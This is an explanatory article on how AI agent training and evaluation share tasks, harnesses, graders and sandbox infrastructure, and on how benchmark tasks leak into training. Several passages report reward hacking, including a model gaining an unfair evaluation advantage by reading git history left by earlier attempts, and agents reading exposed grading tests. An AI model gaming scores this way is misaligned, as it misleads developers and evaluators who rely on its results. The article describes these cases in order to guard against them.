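# Evaluating and training AI agents on the same infrastructure, and keeping the two apart

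## What an agent evaluation and a training environment have in common

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a command line or a web browser, and reads the output before choosing its next call. To evaluate an agent, developers give it a task inside an isolated computer and score the result. They train agents in much the same way. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

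Evaluating an agent and training one both require a task, a place to carry it out and a way to score it, and since 2025 many developers have used the same software for both. Prime Intellect, a company that hosts a public collection of such software, writes in its documentation that RL environments and agent evaluations are "basically the same thing (dataset + harness + scoring rules)". The parts are the same, but people use the score differently. Training raises the score on whatever tasks the developer supplies, while an evaluation should show how the agent performs on tasks it has not practised.

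### One attempt at one bug

A task consists of an instruction, a starting state and a way to score the outcome. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, builds its tasks from resolved bug reports. One report concerned SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, whose function kernS crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code used a variable before giving it a value. The instruction is the text of the bug report, the starting state is the repository before the fix, and the scoring uses tests that came with SymPy's own fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives this task as an example of a sound one.

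The attempt begins when the platform starts a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine that holds the repository and the packages it depends on. Another program, the harness, connects the model to the sandbox. It builds a prompt from the bug report and a list of tools, then sends it to the model. The model might first reply with a command to search the repository for kernS. The harness runs that command in the sandbox and returns the output. The model then opens the function, reproduces the crash with an example, edits a line and runs the example again. Every change stays in the sandbox, so a bad edit at step four is still there at step ten. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished, or when it hits a limit on steps or time.

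The grader, the part that turns an outcome into a score, then runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the original code and should pass after a correct fix. For this bug, the test checks that kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") equals 2*x/(x-1). The second group passed before the fix and must still pass, which catches an agent that repairs kernS by breaking something else. SWE-bench does not show the agent the tests. The score is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Tests suit code well, but other kinds of work need other graders. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists judging models and human reviewers alongside programs.

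A rollout is one whole attempt, from the first prompt to the score. Anthropic calls it a "trial". The environment is everything the agent acts in, together with whatever scores it: tasks, tools, sandbox and grader. The field has not settled on these terms. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter post for the research organisation Epoch AI, note that some people use "environment" for a single container with one task and others use it for a large collection. "Harness" also has two meanings. Anthropic distinguishes the agent harness, which is the program just described, from the evaluation harness, which runs many tasks and adds up the results. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" alone to mean the program around the model.

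*MCP-Universe RL* (2026) describes a training framework for tool-using agents that keeps each environment running through both the attempt and the scoring, because the hidden tests may run in the same container that the agent has just edited. Anything the agent left there can then affect the score. This makes reward hacking possible, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require.

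*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop in the standard mathematics of RL, as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step t, the agent sees only an observation of the sandbox's state, such as the output of the last command, and its action helps determine the next state. The agent may receive rewards along the way. In the kernS task it receives only one, at the end, which has to serve as the reward for every command in the rollout.

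### Two uses for the same eight scores

Suppose the agent attempts the kernS task eight times, in eight fresh sandboxes, and succeeds three times.

If an agent succeeds in three of eight attempts, an evaluator reports a pass rate of 37.5%. The evaluator is usually testing a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights from one point in training, and the test doesn't change those weights. Eight attempts give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 17 percentage points. The evaluator also has to choose whether to measure how often the agent succeeds at least once in several tries or how often it succeeds every time. If the true rate is 37.5% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three tries is 76%, and the chance of three successes is 5%. Anthropic recommends the first measure for tools where one success is enough and the second for agents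 that customers depend on.

A trainer feeds the same eight scores into an update. The method in widest use for tasks with a checkable answer is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each rollout with the other rollouts on the same task and computes an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation. The mean here is 0.375. For rewards of 0 and 1, with k successes among G rollouts, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give σ = √(k(G − k)) / G, which comes to √15 / 8, or about 0.484. Each success therefore gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29 and each failure gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77. Three times 1.29 equals five times 0.77, apart from rounding, so the pushes up and down balance. The exact values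 depend on convention, as *OR Else* (2026) points out: a programmer who computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G gets +1.21 and −0.72.

The optimiser then changes the weights to make what the model wrote in the three successful rollouts more probable and what it wrote in the five failures less probable, in proportion to the advantages. GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout the same advantage. In agent training the record also includes tool output, but Lee and colleagues apply the advantage only to the tokens the model wrote.

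This assigns credit coarsely. In a successful rollout, the edit that fixed kernS gets +1.29, but so do the format of each tool call, the order in which the agent looked at files and perhaps some pointless detours. Over many tasks, the credit for detours should cancel out, since they turn up in failures too. Habits that help in this particular harness, or with this particular grader, will be reinforced because they do raise the score.

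If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group gives the optimiser no direction to move in. (The formula then becomes zero divided by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) Bay and Yearick prove a more precise result for rewards of 0 and 1. Ignoring the extra terms that keep updates small, the update on one task equals σ times the difference between the average direction of the successes and that of the failures.

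| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0.48 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Unanimous groups, in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, are common. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 5%, about 66% of groups of eight rollouts will be unanimous. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates. The share depends on the model and the tasks, and may differ for agent work. Trainers deal with this by selecting tasks. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), the report on an open model from Prime Intellect, describes discarding tasks that the model always fails or always solves. Several of Barber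 and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, before they considered a task worth training on.

An evaluator can use tasks with any success rate. A check for lost abilities should produce eight successes out of eight. Eight failures are also informative, although Anthropic warns that a zero success rate over many attempts usually indicates a broken task rather than an incapable agent. So a good training set and a good test set may differ in difficulty even when every other part is identical.

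### Why developers want one system, and what it puts at risk

One reason to use the same environments for training and evaluation is that they are expensive to build. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000, and one mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack. Once a developer has paid for an environment, using it as a benchmark as well costs little more. The underlying infrastructure is also hard to build twice. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox platform of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, on which one unit of about 160 machines serves about 3 million sandboxes a day. DeepSeek runs both training rollouts and periodic evaluations on it. According to the paper, the two follow a similar path until the end, when a training rollout updates the weights and an evaluation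 rollout only measures them.

A shared system also makes scores easier to compare. Lee and colleagues ran one unmodified model, Qwen3-4B, on a benchmark of medical-record tasks through several harnesses, and its success rate ranged from about 4% to 36%. A developer who trains in one harness and tests in another could therefore see a large change in score unrelated to what the model learned about the tasks. Running the test on the training system also lets the team see a problem early enough to change the run. Senghaas and colleagues used one family of environment packages, built with a library called verifiers, for data generation, supervised fine-tuning (training on example solutions), RL and evaluation.

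If the kernS task is used for both training and evaluation, GRPO raises the probability of whatever preceded a pass, and after enough updates the agent may well succeed eight times out of eight. That figure would be accurate for this one bug, which SymPy's developers closed years ago. But the purpose of the evaluation is to learn how the agent handles bugs it has not seen, and the score is no longer useful for that because better debugging and a memorised edit would both produce it.

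OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some of the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI attributes this to the tasks coming from public repositories, which many model developers use as training data, and compares such exposure to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. Running the tests on entirely separate machines would not have prevented this exposure.

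### Five things to share

"Separate" can therefore mean several things. Training and testing can have any of five things in common:

| Shared thing | In the kernS example | What can pass from training into the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The bug report, the starting code and this bug's tests | The fix itself |
| Environments | The SymPy repository, its installed packages and the tools | Knowledge of where things are and how this sandbox behaves |
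| Harnesses | The prompt, the format of tool calls and the limits on steps | Fluency in one way of working |
| Graders | The script that runs the tests and the rule that both groups must pass | Habits that satisfy this grader, including any that exploit its faults |
| Running services | The machines that create sandboxes and generate the model's text | Leftover files, cached data and delays from competing jobs |

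The rows overlap, since an environment by definition includes its tasks and its grader. The tasks and the grader have their own rows because a developer can replace either one without changing the rest of the environment.

Separating evaluation from training in one row of the table does not separate them in the others. The most common precaution, for example, is to keep the test tasks out of training. If a new task is another bug in SymPy, the agent has still trained on that repository. If it comes from a different repository, the agent still works through the harness it trained in, and a trick that worked on the grader during training may work again, even in a new harness. Conversely, a team can run its tests on a separate cluster with separate staff and still get a meaningless score if the tasks were in the training data.

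Unlike the items in the other rows, running services can cause problems without affecting the model's weights. Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage in some internal evaluations by reading the git history (the log of code changes) left by earlier test attempts. Training rollouts that use the same storage could leave such a history too. Evaluation and training can also share computing capacity. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system with a mode in which an evaluation uses the engines that generate training rollouts, and training generation halts until the evaluation ends.

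The term "held-out", meaning kept out of training, is therefore incomplete unless the writer says what was held out. Lee and colleagues kept training and test tasks separate throughout, and for each benchmark they trained on three harnesses and held out a fourth. They did not separate the execution framework, the containers or the graders, and did not need to, because they wanted to isolate the effect of the harness.

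### What kinds of evidence there are

In an audit, reviewers examine the material itself by reading the tasks, trying to break the graders or searching training data for test items. For its 2026 audit, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. An audit like this can establish that a fault exists, but not how often a given model benefited from it. The 59.4% rate also does not apply to the full benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently.

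Controlled experiments come closest to showing cause. A team trains the same model twice, changing one row of the table between runs, and compares the results. Because training is expensive, the models are small. Lee and colleagues mainly trained a 4-billion-parameter model and ran many of their conditions only once. We can only guess whether a frontier model would respond the same way, though the guess is often reasonable.

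Measurements at successive checkpoints of a real training run avoid the problem of scale. They can show when behaviour changed and by how much. But a production run changes many things at once, so the cause usually remains unknown.

Interviews can reveal practices that companies do not publish. Barber and Denain heard from 18 people at environment startups and AI developers, half in calls and half in writing. They are anonymous, nobody can check their figures, and some don't know the relevant facts. One founder thought it would be hard to say whether customers used his company's environments for RL or to produce example solutions.

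Developers' own reports are the best source on how a system works, because the people who built it wrote them, but their claims about how well it works warrant more caution. DeepSeek is the only source for its figure of 3 million sandboxes a day, and when a developer reports that it kept its training and tests cleanly separated, usually no one else can check.

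## How task packages and frameworks serve both uses

Much of what training and testing share comes in task packages. Someone writes a task once, in a format that several programs can load, and each user decides whether to use it to test a model or train one. Most of these formats and programs are open source, so anyone can look up what a system permits, but that doesn't show how laboratories use it. Even if a manual explains how to train on any taskset (a collection of tasks with a common format and scoring method) and advises users to hold some tasks out, a company may not have trained on a benchmark or followed the advice.

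### From test format to training format

SWE-bench appeared in 2023 as a test, and in 2024 SWE-Gym offered training tasks in the same form.

The first version of verifiers, the shared library used for INTELLECT-3's environments, came out in January 2025 (Brown 2026, *verifiers 0.4.1*). In August 2025 Prime Intellect opened the Environments Hub, a public registry for packages built with it. Senghaas and colleagues explain that they wanted a registry because many RL frameworks kept environments as subfolders of the training code, so outsiders had to find their way around the whole training system just to add a task or run an evaluation. On the Hub, each environment is a Python package with its own version number. Hugging Face's *Exploring Environments Hub* describes early entries, including evaluation environments for the mathematics competition AIME-25 and for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of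 command-line tasks, as well as games such as Wordle and 2048 that were used for both training and evaluation.

Terminal-Bench's developers also came to support both uses, starting from evaluation. By their account, virtually every frontier laboratory had used the first version of the benchmark. On 7 November 2025 Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, released a harder version together with Harbor, a new package for running agents in containers. Developers had been asking Merrill and Shaw how to improve agents as well as evaluate them, so Harbor included interfaces for producing rollouts for RL and supervised fine-tuning on tasks in the benchmark's format.

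Nous Research also uses a single environment class for RL, benchmarks and generating example solutions. *Environments, Benchmarks & Data Generation* documents how the class defines tasks, runs the agent and scores the output.

### Inside a verifiers environment

In the version of verifiers that Senghaas and colleagues used for INTELLECT-3, an environment has four parts. The kernS bug from SymPy illustrates what each part does.

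The dataset has one row per task. The row for kernS would hold the bug report, which becomes the prompt, and whatever the grader needs, such as test names. The rollout method takes that row and a connection to a model, then runs the loop of model output and tool calls until the attempt ends. A "rubric" computes the score. The last part, the load_environment function, assembles the other three and prepares any resources they need.

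A rubric can combine several reward functions:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

where each f is the result of one function and each w is its weight. For kernS, one function might return 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise, with a weight of 1. Another might count the agent's turns with a weight of 0, which records the number without affecting the reward. A trainer who wanted shorter rollouts could give a small weight to a function that favours them, but then the "score" would no longer be a plain pass rate. An evaluator who reuses the package needs to know which weights produced the number.

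Training and evaluation call the same rollout method and the same rubric, but the calling program keeps different data in each case. An evaluator needs only the score and a readable transcript. The trainer, a framework called prime-rl, also receives token IDs, log-probabilities and attention masks (which mark the positions the model should take into account).

Token IDs are the numbers by which the model represents pieces of text. The trainer needs the exact IDs because one string can often be split in several ways. If the model wrote "kernS" as "kern" and "S", but a program later split the saved text into "k", "ern" and "S", the optimiser would adjust the probabilities of tokens that the model never chose. The log-probabilities record how likely each token was when the model wrote it. Methods such as GRPO compare that with the token's probability under the current weights:

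ρ = π_now / π_then = exp(log π_now − log π_then)

If a token had a probability of 0.50 during the rollout and has 0.60 after some updates, the ratio ρ is 1.2. The optimiser uses this ratio to limit how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. A benchmark script that saves only text and scores lacks the rollout probabilities this kind of training needs, however good its tasks and tests are. Much of the work of turning a test into a training environment is recording these extra numbers.

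The package also has to work alongside others. The EnvGroup feature joins the datasets of several environments and adds a column identifying each row's source, so that each rollout goes to the right loop and rubric. This let Senghaas and colleagues train on mathematics, code and web research at once without special code for the mixture. They compare an RL environment to a dataset in supervised training because a developer can write, test and version it separately from the trainer.

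### Splitting off the harness

A drawback of this design for agents was that the package included the harness, the program that drove the model. A developer who wanted a different harness had to change the environment or write a new one. INTELLECT-3, for example, had two software-engineering environments, each built around a different harness.

In July 2026, Prime Intellect's *verifiers v1* previewed a new design with three separate layers. The taskset contains the data, any task-specific tools, and the scoring. The harness can be a simple loop or a commercial coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex. The runtime is where the harness runs, which can be a process on the user's computer, a local container or a remote sandbox. A user can run a taskset with any compatible harness in any of these runtimes. However, Prime Intellect recommends local processes only for debugging, because one rollout might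 alter a configuration file that other rollouts use.

The word "environment" has changed meaning. Prime Intellect now uses it for the control flow among one or more agents, such as when one agent attempts a task and a model then judges the attempt. A taskset is "the collection and loader for the work to evaluate or train on".

A commercial agent is built to call its own company's model service, which makes it awkward to train another model with that agent. Verifiers therefore places an interception server between the agent's harness and the model. The server accepts requests in the format the harness already uses, forwards them to the model and records the exchange. It can also set sampling options that the harness doesn't expose, or rewrite web search results to remove a leaked answer.

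This server handles training and evaluation differently, even when the taskset and harness are the same. In an evaluation, it relays requests and replies unchanged so as not to disturb the agent. In training, it converts the prompt into tokens itself, sends those to the model and gets back the token IDs and log-probabilities. Prime Intellect's announcement doesn't compare the scores from the two methods, which should ideally match.

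The record of a rollout, called a trace, serves both evaluation and training. Earlier versions of the trace saved the whole prompt again at every turn, while the current one saves each message once. If an agent takes 200 turns and each adds 1,000 tokens, this reduces storage from about 20 million tokens to 200,000. The new trace also supports harnesses that replace a long conversation with a summary and continue from there. If this happens twice, the rollout has three separate stretches of conversation, or branches, which count as one scored attempt in evaluation and three samples in training.

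With a separate harness, a team can train with one harness and test with another without rewriting the tasks or the grader. This makes it easier to find out whether a skill depends on the harness. The design makes it just as easy to use one harness for both training and testing.

### Four hooks around one attempt

A taskset's author writes a few hooks, which are functions that the framework calls at fixed points. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, also from July 2026, outlines them for coding tasks. Each task stores the commit (saved version of the code) that the agent starts from, a patch containing the tests, and a "gold patch" with a known correct fix.

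For the kernS bug, the framework would start a sandbox from an image of SymPy. The setup hook then prepares the repository at the commit before the fix. Next, the harness runs, and the agent searches, edits and tries things out. When the agent stops, the finalize hook copies its changes into the trace, so people can read what the agent did even after the sandbox is gone.

The reward hook then restores the original test files, in case the agent changed them, applies the patch with the hidden tests, and runs the benchmark's own grading code. It returns 1 if both groups of tests pass.

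The validate hook checks the task without running an agent. The task must score 1 with the gold patch applied, and must not score 1 with no changes. A separate command runs both checks in fresh sandboxes, and Prime Intellect used the checks to filter its datasets.

In the published outline, the setup and reward hooks receive only the runtime, and finalize receives the runtime and the trace. None of them takes an argument that indicates whether the rollout is for training or a test. This is deliberate, since the same work should earn the same score in both, but it means that a reward hack also earns the same score in both.

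Prime Intellect changed some tasks before it considered them fit for RL. The containers for R2E-Gym, a set of coding tasks with tests, included the grading tests in a folder the agent could read. The containers for Multi-SWE, a similar set covering several programming languages, included grading scripts and the test patch. Prime Intellect considers this fine for the harnesses the datasets were intended for, but not for a sandbox in which an agent trains. Its versions remove the files at the start and restore them for scoring.

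Prime Intellect, which has seen reward hacks in its own training runs, calls hiding the files "mitigation, not a guarantee", because the grader still runs where the agent worked. In July 2026, grading in a separate sandbox was only on the company's roadmap. Its documentation has since listed a guide to separating the agent's execution from grading.

### A task as a folder

Harbor divides things up differently. In Harbor's *Overview*, a task is a directory with five entries:

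| Entry | Contents | For the kernS bug |
|---|---|---|
| instruction.md | The text the agent reads | The bug report |
| task.toml | Settings such as time limits and memory | A limit on how long the agent may work |
| environment/ | A recipe for the container | SymPy as it was before the fix |
| solution/ | A reference solution | A script that applies SymPy's own fix |
| tests/ | The grader | A script that runs both groups of tests |

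The grader must write a number to a particular file inside the container. For kernS it would write 1 or 0, but Harbor also accepts fractions of a point and several labelled scores. A long task can have a series of steps, each with its own instruction and tests.

The old Terminal-Bench format made it easy to accidentally copy the tests into the container image, where an agent could find them. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* lists this among the errors that the new structure prevents.

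Any framework that can read a Harbor task's folder can run the task without the Harbor program, and several do. Meridian Labs' *Task Format* describes the same folder for users of Inspect, an evaluation framework. Verifiers has a built-in loader for Harbor tasks, and Prime Intellect publishes the few lines of code needed to import Terminal-Bench 2. The developer gives the benchmark's name in Harbor's listing, and the loader fetches the tasks and uses their scoring. Terminal-Bench 2 then works like any other taskset, and prime-rl can train on it.

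That is convenient for evaluators, who get the original tests rather than an imitation. It also means Harbor's maintainers have little control over how people use a task after downloading it.

### Inspect, OpenEnv and NeMo Gym

The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) built Inspect to evaluate models. An Inspect task consists of a dataset, a "solver" and a scorer. The solver runs the model and, for an agent, serves as the harness. Inspect produces scores and detailed logs but does not send them to a trainer.

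OpenEnv, an open-source library with documentation hosted by Hugging Face, builds on the traditional RL interface. A program calls "reset" to begin an episode and "step" to act, and gets back an observation and a reward. Hugging Face's *Evaluating agents with Inspect AI* presents OpenEnv and Inspect as complementary, with OpenEnv providing the environment and the means to train in it, and Inspect providing the evaluation. In its minimal example, a model has to repeat five phrases, the solver passes each answer to an environment that echoes it, and the scorer compares the echo with the target.

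For real use, Hugging Face advises developers to collect held-out episodes, run the evaluation once before training and once after, and report the difference. Readers learn little from a result of 60% after training if they don't know that the model began at 4%. Hugging Face also advises anyone who trained with an "environment factory" (code that creates copies of the environment) to reuse it for the evaluation, so that the evaluation matches training exactly. It allows developers to use the environment's own reward as the score.

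This procedure holds out episodes but keeps the same environment and possibly the same grader. It is a sensible way to measure whether training worked, but it can't show whether the agent would perform well in an unfamiliar environment or has learned to exploit the reward.

NVIDIA designed NeMo Gym for RL. It runs the model, the agent's loop and the task's resources as separate services, with the tools and scoring code in the resources service. A developer can replace the agent's loop without changing the scoring, much as in the newer verifiers.

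| Framework | What it packages | Who supplies the harness | What a trainer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| verifiers, 2025 design | Dataset, rollout method, rubric, loading function | The environment's author | Rewards, token IDs, log-probabilities, masks |
| verifiers v1 | Taskset with data, tools and scoring | The user, from a list or self-written | A trace with rewards and token data, one sample per branch |
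| Harbor | Folder with instruction, container, solution and tests | The user, with any agent that installs in a container | Rollouts and the reward from the score file |
| Inspect | Dataset, solver, scorer | The evaluator, through the solver | Nothing designed for training, only scores and logs |
| OpenEnv | An environment with reset, step and reward | The training code, or an Inspect solver | Observations and rewards |
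| NeMo Gym | Tools, state and scoring code | A separate agent service | Scored rollouts |

Some frameworks support tasks written for others. For example, verifiers v1 launched with full support for Harbor and early ("alpha") support for OpenEnv and NeMo Gym. We can therefore infer little about whether a trainer can load a task from the fact that it was written for an evaluation framework.

### Twenty-three tasksets, one interface

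The clearest example of the merger is the catalogue that Prime Intellect published in July 2026. It contains 23 tasksets and about 365,000 tasks, which the company describes as ready for evaluations and RL training. Eight of the 23 are benchmarks:

| Domain | All tasks | Benchmarks in the same catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | about 198,000 | SWE-bench Pro (731), SWE-bench Verified (500), SWE-bench Multilingual (300), Senior SWE-Bench (50) |
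| Terminal use | about 28,600 | OpenThoughts-TBLite (100), Terminal-Bench 2 (89) |
| Web search | about 137,600 | BrowseComp (1,266), BrowseComp-Plus (830) |

Together the eight hold 3,866 tasks, or about 1% of the total. Some of the other tasksets also contain test material. Multi-SWE includes a test set of 2,132 tasks, and PaperSearchQA, a collection of biomedical research questions, includes 5,000 test questions. Counting these raises the test share to about 3%. The total also includes all 32,079 tasks in SWE-rebench-V2, although that taskset loads only a validated selection of 6,275 by default.

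The tasksets share a common interface, but each keeps its original way of scoring. SWE-bench applies the hidden tests and reads the results. R2E-Gym compares test output with an expected output. The search tasksets mostly use judging models, each with its own instructions, and the WideSeek taskset requires a table and scores its cells. Success rates on different tasksets are therefore not equivalent, even though a user can load them all with the same command.

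The search tasksets also come with questions and scoring but no search tool, so the harness has to supply one. Two laboratories that run BrowseComp through this catalogue could therefore use the same questions and judge and still be testing quite different systems. The exception is BrowseComp-Plus, which includes a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents and a tool for searching it.

To train on a taskset, the user names it in a configuration file. Prime Intellect writes, "Point prime-rl at any taskset id and you're training." The benchmarks have taskset IDs too. The company's published example trains the model GLM-4.5-Air on ScaleSWE, a set of 17,202 Python tasks, and evaluates it on a separate taskset, SWE-bench Verified. Replacing ScaleSWE's ID with SWE-bench Verified's in the training configuration would train the model on the benchmark.

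### What developers gain

The case for using the same package in training and evaluation is strong, first because it keeps scoring consistent. Graders are fiddly to write. For SWE-rebench-V2 alone, Prime Intellect reused about 3,600 lines of the original developers' code just to read test output in different programming languages. If the training and evaluation teams each wrote their own version, the two versions would probably score some rollouts differently, and a difference between training and test scores might come from the parsers.

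The settings also have to be consistent, though. Prime Intellect's hosted training service allows separate sampling options for evaluations, and its *advanced configs* guide suggests turning off a model's step-by-step reasoning during evaluations to speed up scoring. A model that reasons in training but not in the test will get a different score from the same grader.

Reusing task images saves a lot of dull work. Prime Intellect keeps about 135,000 ready-made ones close to its sandboxes. Running a thousand rollouts at once with images from Docker Hub, the usual public source, would quickly hit its download limits. A small laboratory evaluating a model has the same problem as a large one training it, and the catalogue helps both.

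The packages also make results easier to reproduce, because they have version numbers and their authors can fix the versions of the software they depend on. An evaluation file in verifiers can name the taskset, the harness, the harness's version and the sampling settings, so a reader can rerun a published test with the same setup. This matters because Lee and colleagues found that one model's score varied widely between harnesses. Prime Intellect states that verifiers is "as performant as Harbor itself" on the same tasks. It gives no figures in its announcement, but anyone with enough computing capacity could check the claim.

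A developer can get all of these benefits without training on the test tasks, because the benefits come from sharing the format, the harness, the grading code and the images. However, a shared format also makes it easy to train on the test tasks, so safeguards against doing so matter.

### What keeps a benchmark out of training

In prime-rl, very little does. Prime Intellect's *Configuration* guide shows how a user sets up training and evaluation on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The two entries look like this:

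| Setting | Training entry | Evaluation entry |
|---|---|---|
| List in the file | Training sources | Evaluation sources |
| Name | gsm8k | gsm8k-eval |
| Taskset | gsm8k | gsm8k |
| Split | train | test |

The tasks are separate because the user typed "test" in one place and "train" in the other. According to the guide, the same taskset can appear in both lists, for example to use held-out splits. The guide describes no way to mark a taskset as evaluation-only and no check for tasks that appear in both training and evaluation. Its only rule about duplicates is that names must be unique within each list.

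A split also depends on the taskset. According to Prime Intellect's guide *Environments*, version 1 of verifiers treats the split as an ordinary setting that a taskset's author may or may not provide. The guide's minimal example has no split. It generates a hundred questions of the form "What is 7 + 7?", and a user who entered it under both training and evaluation would get the same questions in both. That is harmless in a tutorial, but the same would happen with harder tasks.

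In the older interface, an author did not have to supply a separate evaluation dataset. If there was none, the evaluation command used the training dataset, according to Prime Intellect's *Environments* guide for that interface. Running a standard evaluation on such a package after training would therefore measure the model's performance on tasks it had practised.

Datasets with different names, or different splits of one dataset, can contain the same questions. BrowseComp-Plus has its own ID in the catalogue, but it consists of 830 BrowseComp questions with a fixed set of documents. A team could train on one and test on the other without seeing a duplicate name in its configuration. WideSeek has three splits of 20,000 examples each, but the 60,000 examples contain only 44,632 distinct questions because the splits overlap. If a team trained on one split and tested on another, some test questions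 would also be in the training data.

The lack of a mark in Prime Intellect's guide doesn't show whether Harbor, Inspect or NeMo Gym has one. The closest thing in Harbor's format is a canary string, a unique random code placed in a benchmark's files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. skills.sh's *harbor task creator* (2026) lists an option to add canary strings when creating a task. They were designed to help developers who collect text from the web keep benchmark files out of it. In RL, however, a developer chooses the taskset by name, and the trainer runs it even if its files contain a canary string, unless someone has written a check for one.

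Such a check would not be hard to write. A package could state that its tasks are for evaluation, and the trainer could refuse to load it without an explicit override. The trainer could also compare the text of the questions in the two lists, ignoring the instructions around each question, which would catch the overlap between the BrowseComp sets. Because the software is open source, users could remove either safeguard, so these checks would mainly prevent accidents, such as a wrong split or a copied line in a configuration file. The evaluation label would also have to survive conversion between formats. If Harbor's folder included the label but the verifiers loader dropped it, prime-rl could not check for it.

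## How evaluations run inside a training run

A shared package defines the tasks and the scoring, but other programs decide which weights produce each rollout and what happens to the result. An offline evaluation runs on a saved checkpoint, while an online evaluation runs on the current weights as training continues, so developers get a score every few steps. The online evaluation also runs on machines tuned for training, and some choices that make training fast can change a test score.

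### From a task to new weights

Senghaas and colleagues divide the work of prime-rl, Prime Intellect's training framework, among three parts. Inference servers hold the model and generate text. A trainer, on a separate set of graphics processors (GPUs), computes the weight updates. An orchestrator, a lightweight program that runs on an ordinary processor, passes data between the other two.

The orchestrator takes a task, such as the kernS bug, and requests a group of rollouts from an inference server. The environment package runs and scores them. The orchestrator collects the finished rollouts, drops groups in which the model always succeeded or always failed, and sends the rest to the trainer in batches. The trainer updates the weights, and the orchestrator sends the new weights to the inference servers.

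Prime-rl lets the servers keep generating rollouts with slightly old weights, so they don't sit idle while the trainer computes an update. In the simplest version, they generate the second batch with the original weights while the trainer uses the first batch to compute new ones. The orchestrator also starts a new group whenever one finishes, so a slow rollout doesn't hold up the others.

For an online evaluation, the orchestrator mixes test requests with training requests on the same servers. The trainer doesn't use the test rollouts. Mixing the requests lets training continue during the evaluation, which avoids most of the delay that evaluation would otherwise cause.

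Developers can't measure progress from training rewards alone. Prime-rl sorts tasks into easy, normal and hard pools by how often the model solves them, and it can change how many it draws from each. If it draws more hard tasks as the model improves, the average reward may stay flat. A fixed set of test tasks avoids this problem.

### When the weights change during an attempt

When new weights arrive, the inference servers interrupt generation, load the weights and continue from the same point. One training rollout can therefore contain text from several versions of the model. Prime-rl discards rollouts that span more than a set number of versions. For the remaining rollouts, the trainer uses the recorded log-probabilities to account for the difference between old and new weights.

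An evaluator can't make that correction. If the weights from step 400 produce the first half of a test rollout and those from step 406 produce the second, the score doesn't measure either version of the model. Senghaas and colleagues describe no exception for test rollouts in their account of online evaluation. Unless the software makes one, a test rollout in progress will switch weights when the training rollouts do.

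The model's weights could often change during an evaluation attempt. Prime Intellect describes a two-day training run on software-engineering tasks, and its charts cover about 1,000 steps, which works out to roughly three minutes per step. On DeepSeek's DSec platform, Huang and colleagues measured a median container lifetime of 17.4 minutes. If both figures applied to one system, a typical attempt would span about six updates. Consecutive versions of a model are usually similar, so the effect on the score is probably small, but nobody could reproduce the score exactly because no single checkpoint produced it. Developers can avoid this by keeping the weights fixed on some servers until the evaluation ends, or by saving the checkpoint and testing it offline.

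The servers may also run a rounded copy of the model. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon training recipe that starts from the same base model as INTELLECT-3. In two of its stages, the inference servers ran most layers with 8-bit numbers, while the trainer updated the weights at 16 bits. An online test on those servers would measure the 8-bit copy. For their final comparisons, Senghaas and colleagues tested other companies' models through those companies' own services where possible, to avoid losses from rounding and similar shortcuts.

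### What happens when a sandbox fails

A single training or evaluation job on DSec may request up to 32,000 sandboxes and need them within a short time. With eight attempts per task, that would cover 4,000 tasks. Evaluations are often much smaller. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), the report on the open project OpenThoughts-Agent, used three test suites with 289 tasks in total and ran each task three times, for a total of 867 attempts per model. An online evaluation of that size would have to run under whatever conditions the training load created.

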